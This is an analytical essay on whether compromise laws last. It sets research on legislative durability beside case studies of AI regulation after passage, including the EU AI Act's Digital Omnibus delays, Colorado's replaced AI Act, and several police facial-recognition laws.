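European research suggests that preparation helps laws last. Brenner and Fazekas studied more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom enacted from 2006 to 2012. Governments in all four countries write impact assessments, which estimate a proposal's costs and benefits and usually involve consulting the groups it affects. Laws with an assessment changed less often than those without one, and the difference was largest after power had shifted to parties with other views. The link was stronger in some countries than in others, and the researchers are cautious about claiming that the assessments caused the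 stability.

### Do more vetoes make laws moderate and stable?

The theoretical case for compromise starts from veto players, the people or institutions whose consent a new law needs. Adding veto players should make laws more moderate, because a law's supporters must make concessions to all of them. It should also make laws more stable, because anyone who later wants to change a law needs the same consent.

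Vetoes protect a compromise law only while the parties who hold them disagree about which way to change it. Suppose a law stands at 5 on a scale of strictness, and two parties must agree to any change. One wants to loosen it to 2 and the other wants to tighten it to 8, so each blocks the other. If an election then replaces the stricter party with one that wants 4, both parties prefer 4 to 5 and can loosen the law. Borghetto and Mäder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, found this pattern in 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003, where major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted.

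Stephenson accepts that vetoes make laws harder to repeal, but argues that this can make the laws more extreme. Supporters who temporarily control the whole government can pass any version they like. They have a reason to make concessions if the next majority could easily repeal the law, but can leave them out if vetoes would protect it.

In his numerical example, a law is worth 4 to its supporters, and its opponents lose 2 from it. Passing it takes 2 units of time and political effort from the supporters, and repealing it would take 0.5 from the opponents. Each unit of concessions moves one unit of value from the supporters to the opponents. Concessions of 1.5 make the law safe from repeal, because the opponents then lose only 0.5 from it, no more than the effort a repeal would take. This moderate law is worth 4 − 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 to its supporters. An extreme law, with no concessions, is worth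 4*s* − 2, where *s* is the probability that it survives the next election.

The table compares two systems. In the first, one party always controls the whole government, and each party has an even chance of winning. In the second, control is divided half the time, and either side can then block a new law or a repeal.

| | One party always in full control | Control divided half the time |
|---|---|---|
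| Chance that supporters can pass the law alone | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance that an extreme law survives (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of an extreme law to supporters | 0 | 1 |
| Value of a moderate law to supporters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Version they pass | Moderate | Extreme |
| Average cost to opponents | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.375 |

Opponents do worse on average in the system with more vetoes, even though supporters get fewer chances to pass a law there. With these numbers, supporters switch to the extreme version once the chance of divided control reaches 25 percent. If control is nearly always divided, hardly any law can pass without the other side's consent, so the usual argument for vetoes holds again.

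In the model, every law with enough concessions survives, which is consistent with the idea that compromises last. But the model also shows why long survival is weak evidence of compromise: a law that has stood for decades may be one-sided, with opponents who never had the votes to repeal it.

Stephenson presents this as a possibility that the data have not ruled out. His model assumes that passing the law does not affect the next election and that the law's important effects come later. It also excludes rules that legislators must renew, so it fits the permanent preemption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act better than the three-year preemption in the June draft. Companies would have needed a new law to keep the June preemption beyond three years. Safety advocates who disliked the permanent version would have needed a new majority to remove it.

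### Laws that create their own defenders

Knowing who can veto a change to a law doesn't tell us who would bother to. In a chapter of Jenkins and Patashnik's *Living Legislation* (2012), Patashnik compares two reforms that economists admired, airline deregulation and the Tax Reform Act of 1986. The tax reform closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but later Congresses opened new loopholes and raised rates. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, has lasted.

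Patashnik attributes the difference to how each reform affected the groups around it. Airlines reorganised their routes and businesses to compete freely, and Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares. Returning to the old system would have hurt companies with the means to resist. The tax reform did much less to change who lobbied Congress and why. Taxpayers in general gained, but no organised group had enough at stake to defend the reform against new requests for loopholes.

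Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe such effects as functional entrenchment. American legislatures cannot declare a law unrepealable, but Levinson and Sachs identify three ways they can make repeal politically difficult. Legislators can strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to an institution that favours their side. President Franklin Roosevelt used the first method when he designed Social Security, the American state pension, so that its beneficiaries would defend it. A climate law could use all three by creating tradeable emissions permits that their owners would want to protect, driving polluting firms abroad, and giving power to a sympathetic agency.

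AI laws can also create defenders. A yearly audit requirement creates income for auditors, who then have a reason to defend it. Companies that have paid for safety teams have a reason to want their competitors to face the same costs. Disclosure rules probably create fewer defenders, because a company that already published its safety plans has invested little to comply, and the people the rules protect may not know the rules exist. Preemption is an example of moving decisions elsewhere, since it shifts them from state legislatures to Congress.

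A study of American referendums by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, summarised in *How long do policy changes matter?*, casts doubt on the idea that policies often build their own support. He collected more than 800 state policies that voters had approved or rejected since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Chance plays a large part in such close results, so the approved and rejected policies should be similar in other respects.

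After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in force. Just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones were also in force, because states had adopted them later. Passage therefore made a difference of about 40 percentage points. A simple count of surviving policies would have overstated this effect, since some would have become law anyway.

Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies gain support, from opponents or anyone else, once they are in force. His data best fit the explanation that people turn their attention to other issues after the vote. Policies that directly affected many people, or that had received a lot of news coverage before the election, were less persistent.

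These results also weaken the argument that a law needs broad consent to last, because every policy in the main sample had divided voters almost evenly. But Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if any version of it survives, so his figures show little about how much later amendments weakened it. He also sees signs that policies don't last as long when there is more room to negotiate. In his narrative review of congressional legislation, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. This is a reason for caution about AI laws, because legislators can easily adjust their fines, deadlines and compute thresholds.

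Patashnik's account may still be right about reforms that reorganise an industry, as airline deregulation did. Most referendums do nothing of the kind.

### Two predictions for compromise AI laws

The research supports two opposite predictions. A compromise AI law may be stable because its main opponents accepted it and any later change needs the consent of people who disagree about what to change. Or it may be fragile because it is no group's first choice, so each group works to recover what it gave up and none defends the whole text.

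| What to look at | Evidence for stability | Evidence for fragility |
|---|---|---|
| A new majority | Leaves the main duties alone | Soon weakens or delays them |
| Groups that accepted the deal | Oppose reopening it, even to get changes they want | Ask for the clauses they lost |
| Amendments | Corrections, or changes in both directions | Mostly changes in favour of one side |
| Money and enforcement | Steady budgets and regular cases | The text survives but its office has no staff |
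| One-sided laws on similar subjects | End or change sooner than the compromise | Last longer than the compromise |

The comparison in the last row is the most important, because a new majority may also rewrite laws that one side imposed. A single compromise that is delayed or survives an election does not show how stable compromises are in general.

If the American findings apply to AI, compromise AI laws should be amended or delayed more often than repealed. They should also be weakened more often than strengthened where companies have lawyers watching every deadline and the people who benefit from the laws are not organised. A law with paid auditors or a well-funded agency should be more durable than one that relies on the public taking an interest in published documents.

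Expectations about whether a law will last can be self-fulfilling. In their report posted on Grantome, Maltzman and Shipan point out that people will not invest in complying with a law they expect legislators to repeal or revise. Companies that put off investing then have a reason to lobby for a delay, while those that prepared early would be hurt by one. Legislators who hint that they may reopen a deal can therefore leave fewer companies willing to defend it.

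### How AI laws differ from the laws in these studies

Most of the evidence concerns American federal laws, which no higher legislature can override. Congress could override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois even if those laws survived every state election. Political control also changes differently in a state where one party dominates for decades, or in the EU, where national governments change at different times.

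AI also changes faster than most subjects that legislatures regulate. Researchers measure the survival of ordinary laws in decades, and in Ragusa's analysis the risk of repeal peaks about ten years after enactment. SB 53 was little more than a year old in December 2026. Ten years after a frontier-model law passes, its definitions may describe models that nobody uses. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies in general last so long that technology may make them obsolete before politicians repeal them.

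The referendum study found that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Inattention is less likely to protect AI laws while the industry and its critics spend heavily on elections and each new generation of models restarts the debate.

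## What happened to AI laws after they were passed

The EU and Colorado each enacted a broad AI law in 2024 and changed it before its main duties took effect. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by at least a year and loosened some others. Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it with a lighter one, so the original never applied to anyone. Older laws on police use of facial recognition have a mixed record. Virginia and New Orleans loosened strict bans within two years, and California let one expire. But Washington State's SB 6280, which both the ACLU and the sheriffs had opposed, was still in the state's code in 2025.

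### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a "Digital Omnibus", a law that changes several others at once. Two committees of the European Parliament backed their own version in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Cooley dates the final adoption to 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

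The table draws on Niestadt and Cooley.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with listed uses, such as hiring and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or similar tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
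| Systems with a listed use that the provider considers not high-risk | Provider must register them | No registration | Simplified registration |
| AI literacy (staff knowing enough about the AI they work with) | Companies must ensure it | Commission and governments promote it | Commission and governments support companies in developing it |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Six months later | 2 December 2026 |
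| "Nudifier" systems | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The new ban covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably be made to do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Companies and people who use these systems break the ban only if they use them to make such material. The Council and Parliament each added a ban in March that the Commission had not proposed.

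The official reason for the delay, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that supervise companies and check their systems. This had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". A company that sells hiring software, for example, has to show that its system is accurate and that people can oversee it. Without a standard, it had to guess how much testing would satisfy a regulator, and in some countries it did not yet know who the regulator would be.

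This was a real problem, and the original Act's fixed dates helped cause it. National governments were also partly to blame, because they had approved the Act in the Council but were then slow to name the authorities it required.

The Commission's proposal would have corrected the fault by starting the duties only once the tools existed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that they were ready, the duties for listed uses would have applied from 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, as CCIA Europe had asked. These are the latest dates the Commission's version would have allowed. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have the same problem in December 2027.

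### Simplification or deregulation

Civil-liberties groups did not accept that the changes were technical. EDRi urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal, arguing in *AI Omnibus deal* that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, money, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening it. EDRi also warned that if legislators can reopen a law before it applies, powerful groups "can treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

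The missing standards are a good reason to postpone the duties that depend on them, but not to relax the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025 and which a company can meet by training its staff. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from the literacy change, which has nothing to do with the standards, and between €68 million and €204 million would come from the new timetable.

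Delays in the standards also don't easily explain the plan to delete registration. The plan would have let providers keep exempting their own systems while removing the main safeguard on those exemptions. Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion, though EDRi points out that providers will now have to publish less about each system.

The EU's data protection authorities took a position between the Commission's and EDRi's. They supported the general aim of fixing implementation problems, but opposed deleting registration and changing the literacy duty. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, supported tying the deadlines to the standards, but did not want providers to be able to decide that a system was not high-risk without telling anyone outside the company. Neither body sells AI, and both saw a case for delay without accepting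 the other changes. EDRi's charge of deregulation is therefore strongest on literacy and registration and weakest on the delay. EDRi still has a point about the delay because, whoever was at fault, people judged by these systems will go without the Act's protections for up to 16 months longer.

The Commission did not assess the effects of its proposal beforehand, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Its own guidelines call for an assessment when it can choose between policy options, and it plainly could, since the legislators chose a different timetable. The European research found that laws with impact assessments changed less often, which is a mild reason to expect further changes.

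Industry groups welcomed the omnibus and wanted more. Their requests in early 2026, before the final deal, fared as follows:

- The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the high-risk duties to start a year after the standards were in place. They got fixed dates, which may or may not leave companies that long.
- CCIA Europe wanted a year's grace for marking AI-generated content. Companies got four months.
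- A group of business organisations wanted existing product-safety laws to cover AI in all the products they already regulate. The legislators agreed only for machinery.

In the Commission's consultation, smaller companies asked more for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance than for changes to the law. SME United, an association of small businesses, wanted the rules' start dates to depend on when the standards were ready. That would have protected its members better than the fixed dates do if the standards are late again.

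The original compromise was only part of the reason the Act was reopened. In 2023, negotiators had fought hardest over live facial recognition and general-purpose models, but the omnibus left the police exceptions and the duties on model developers in place. It changed duties that depended on work others had not finished. This incoherence made the Act easy to reopen, but the decision to go further than the unfinished standards required came from a wider campaign to cut the burden on European business, which the Commission had announced in February 2025 and national leaders supported.

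Without a deal, the duties would have applied on 2 August 2026 as planned, which also helped those who wanted a delay. EDRi could accept that outcome and so had good reason to ask for a rejection, but governments and companies that were not ready could not accept it. By June, the legislators had only weeks left to write a better bill.

### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. As the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out, developers of such systems, and the deployers who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer would be presumed to have done so if it ran a risk-management programme, assessed each system's impact, reviewed each system every year, and let people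 correct their data and appeal against a decision. The duties were to start on 1 February 2026.

Only one of the 17 witnesses at a House hearing on 4 May 2024 supported the bill as it stood. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, sat on the same panel and both opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). The ACLU of Colorado, the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet asked for amendments.

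Critics disagreed about what was wrong with Colorado's AI law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was "very weak" and the exemption for small businesses too wide. He still thought the bill was as good as he could hope for, since it began as model legislation by a company that sells hiring software. Workday, which sells such software, said it had worked with legislators in other states but not in Colorado, and it congratulated the governor on the law. The Colorado Technology Association called the process "rushed" and objected to the right of appeal, arguing that people cannot tell whether an algorithm discriminated against them and so would appeal any decision they disliked.

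The state's officials were divided too. The attorney general's office feared that the bill had too few guardrails, while Governor Jared Polis thought it might have too many, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor, had planned to pass it alongside an identical bill in Connecticut, but that state's governor threatened a veto. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut, although Polis's administration wanted a task force instead.

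Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state laws. The Consumer Technology Association had urged him to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Earlier that month, Polis had said he was comfortable with the bill because its distant start date left "ample time" for improvements.

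The late start helped win the governor's signature, but it also made the law easy to undo. For 21 months, no company had to comply and nobody could use the new rights. Companies that had not yet spent money on compliance had no investment to protect, and no Coloradan could tell legislators about successfully appealing a loan refusal under the law. Opponents could lobby against the start date, and the governor had invited them to ask for changes.

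### Delay and replacement in Colorado

Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, so Polis added the issue to the agenda of a special session that August. Rodriguez proposed replacing the 2024 law with SB 25B-004. Consumer groups, unions and the ACLU supported the bill, most business groups asked for amendments, and NetChoice opposed it. The bill passed its first committee 4–3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025). Within days, legislators gave up on replacing the law. The amended bill only delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) notes. Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*.

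Polis then convened a working group, which spent about six months on a new framework. Meanwhile, the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI sued over the old law in April 2026, claiming that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. It adds that the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. A federal court order of 27 April also blocked enforcement during the lawsuit, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

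Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records support from both the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association.

The next table counts the witnesses at one hearing on each of the three bills.

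| Hearing | Support | Want amendments | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205, House committee, May 2024 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| SB 25B-004, Senate committee, August 2025 | 26 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| SB 26-189, Senate committee, May 2026 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

These counts are rough because some organisations sent more than one witness, and supporters of the 2024 bill may have gone to its earlier Senate hearing instead. The mix of supporters is more informative than their number. In August 2025 the bill had twice as many supporters as its replacement had in May 2026, but almost none were from business, and the rewrite failed. The replacement's supporters came from both sides.

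The two sides agreed to drop preventive duties and keep individual rights. Colorado's SB 26-189 removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when a covered AI system materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for a plain explanation, correct wrong data and request a review by a person. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing them. California had also moved from a standard of care in SB 1047 to disclosure in SB 53, but its governor had vetoed the stricter version, while Colorado's was already law.

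The ACLU probably supported the lighter law because the alternative had become weaker. In the summer of 2025, the alternative to a new deal was the original act, which was due to start within months. By May 2026, the attorney general would not enforce that act, the federal government was fighting it in court and the governor wanted to replace it. Consumer Reports and several labour groups still asked for a stronger bill. EPIC considers the lost duties among the most important in the original act, and it also complained that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt.

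The sponsors presented the new law as settling what the old one had left unresolved. Senate President James Coleman said the bill reflected "years of work to find the right policy framework", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

Bargaining resumed within months over the attorney general's rules for applying the law. The law's duties depend on whether a system "materially influences" a decision. The draft rules of 6 October presume that it does when a decision-maker has seen the system's output about a person and the decision agrees with it. The company can rebut this, for instance by showing that its staff independently reviewed substantial other information.

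Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption that software influenced a decision confuses correlation with causation. It would apply even when a careful reviewer reached the same conclusion as the software for different reasons. The objection is logically correct, but only the company knows how it reached its decision, and few people refused a job could prove that the software had mattered. A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records.

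Crenshaw also asked the state to start the duties at least twelve months after the final rules, grant a grace period, or stage the dates. Two days later EPIC published objections to the same draft, made jointly with two consumer groups. EPIC called the rules a positive step but thought deployers could use many of them to avoid responsibility. The replacement therefore drew criticism from both sides before it took effect. On 20 November it was still due to start on 1 January, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*.

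How far compromise caused the first law's failure depends on what counts as the compromise. Amendments softened the text in 2024 but won over neither industry nor labour, so no group both accepted the deal and would defend it. The late start date was the concession that got the bill signed, and opponents used the delay against the law. The lawsuit and the federal campaign against state AI laws came later and would probably have targeted any strict state law on the subject.

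### Facial recognition laws

In 2021 Virginia came close to banning police facial recognition by barring local and campus police from buying or using it unless a later state law expressly allowed it. Police had an obvious reason to seek such a law, and one passed within a year. From July 2022, they could use the software for listed purposes if it had scored at least 98 percent accuracy in federal tests, but they could not treat a match as probable cause. Civil-liberties groups had objected that the new law did not require a warrant.

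New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after murders had risen sharply, the city council voted 4–2 to let the police use it to investigate violent crime, as the mayor and the police department had asked. The council still did not allow it for general surveillance.

In 2019, California passed a law that banned police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years from January 2020. The civil-liberties groups behind it would have preferred a permanent ban but accepted a temporary one to get the law passed. An attempt to extend the ban failed in 2022, and it lapsed on 1 January 2023. The compromise directly caused the lapse, because it required supporters to win a majority to keep the ban instead of requiring opponents to win one to repeal it.

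Washington's SB 6280 took effect in July 2021. It was still in force five years after the governor signed it, although by the usual reasoning about broad coalitions it should have been the most fragile of these laws. One possible explanation is that its opponents wanted opposite changes, so supporters of either change would have had to defeat the other side as well as Microsoft. Another is that the law requires little of police departments, so they had little reason to try to change it.

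### Comparing the cases

| Law | Support when it passed | Type of rule | First change | Time from passage to first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Broad: large majority in Parliament, and the national governments | Bans with exceptions, duties on companies | Delay, some lighter duties and a new ban | About two years |
| Colorado's SB 24-205, 2024 | Narrow: business and unions both critical | Duty of care, with assessments and rights of appeal | Delay, then replacement by a lighter law | 15 months, with replacement after 24 |
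| Virginia's facial recognition law, 2021 | Broad: both parties | Near-ban | Replacement by conditional use | About one year |
| New Orleans's ordinance, 2020 | Council majority and civil-liberties groups | Ban | Exception for violent crime | 19 months |
| California's body-camera law, 2019 | Legislative majority, with police groups opposed | Temporary ban | Expiry | About three years |
| Washington's SB 6280, 2020 | Narrow: ACLU and sheriffs both opposed | Conditional use | No repeal or replacement by 2025 | More than five years |

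The table excludes New York's RAISE Act because the governor would sign it only if it was amended, so the change was part of the original bargain. The frontier-model laws of California and Illinois are too new to compare.

Strict bans did not last longer than compromises. All three bans on police use were loosened or ended within about three years, and Virginia replaced its near-ban with the kind of conditional rule that Washington had chosen from the start. A supporter of bans could answer that even a short ban is worth having, because it keeps the police from building systems around the technology and because the law that replaces it may be stricter than a first law would have been. Virginia's accuracy requirement gives this argument some support. But the two American laws that imposed conditions, Washington's SB 6280 and Colorado's AI Act, fared very differently, so there is no sign that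 compromise protects a law either.

AI laws seem more likely to change when those with the power to change them agree on the direction. The number of groups that supported a law explains little. The EU's AI Act and Virginia's near-ban had broad support and changed within about two years, while Washington State's SB 6280 had little support and survived. In Brussels, the Commission, most governments and a large majority in Parliament's committees all wanted later dates. In Colorado, the governor and industry both wanted lighter duties, and the sponsor eventually proposed them. No such agreement formed in Washington State.

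Legislators were somewhat less likely to change rules that were already in force. In the EU, the bans and the duties on model developers had started by August 2025, and the omnibus left them intact. The high-risk duties had not started and were postponed. The literacy duty was an exception, because legislators relaxed it after it had applied for more than a year.

Six laws are too few to settle any of this, and they are not a fair sample. Reversals make the news, so bans that failed are easier to find than bans that are still in place. The cases also share political circumstances that might have led to the same outcomes for different laws. Virginia and New Orleans acted in the same year, when crime was a leading political issue. The EU and Colorado both reconsidered in 2025 and 2026, when governments were worried about falling behind in AI and the Trump administration was attacking state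 laws.

The most recent laws have also had little time to fail. SB 6280 has not ended yet, but that does not show it is permanent. Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. A second delay to either would be better evidence of fragility than the first, because the EU would have had 16 more months to finish its standards, and Colorado's law had the support of both the ACLU and the state's technology companies.
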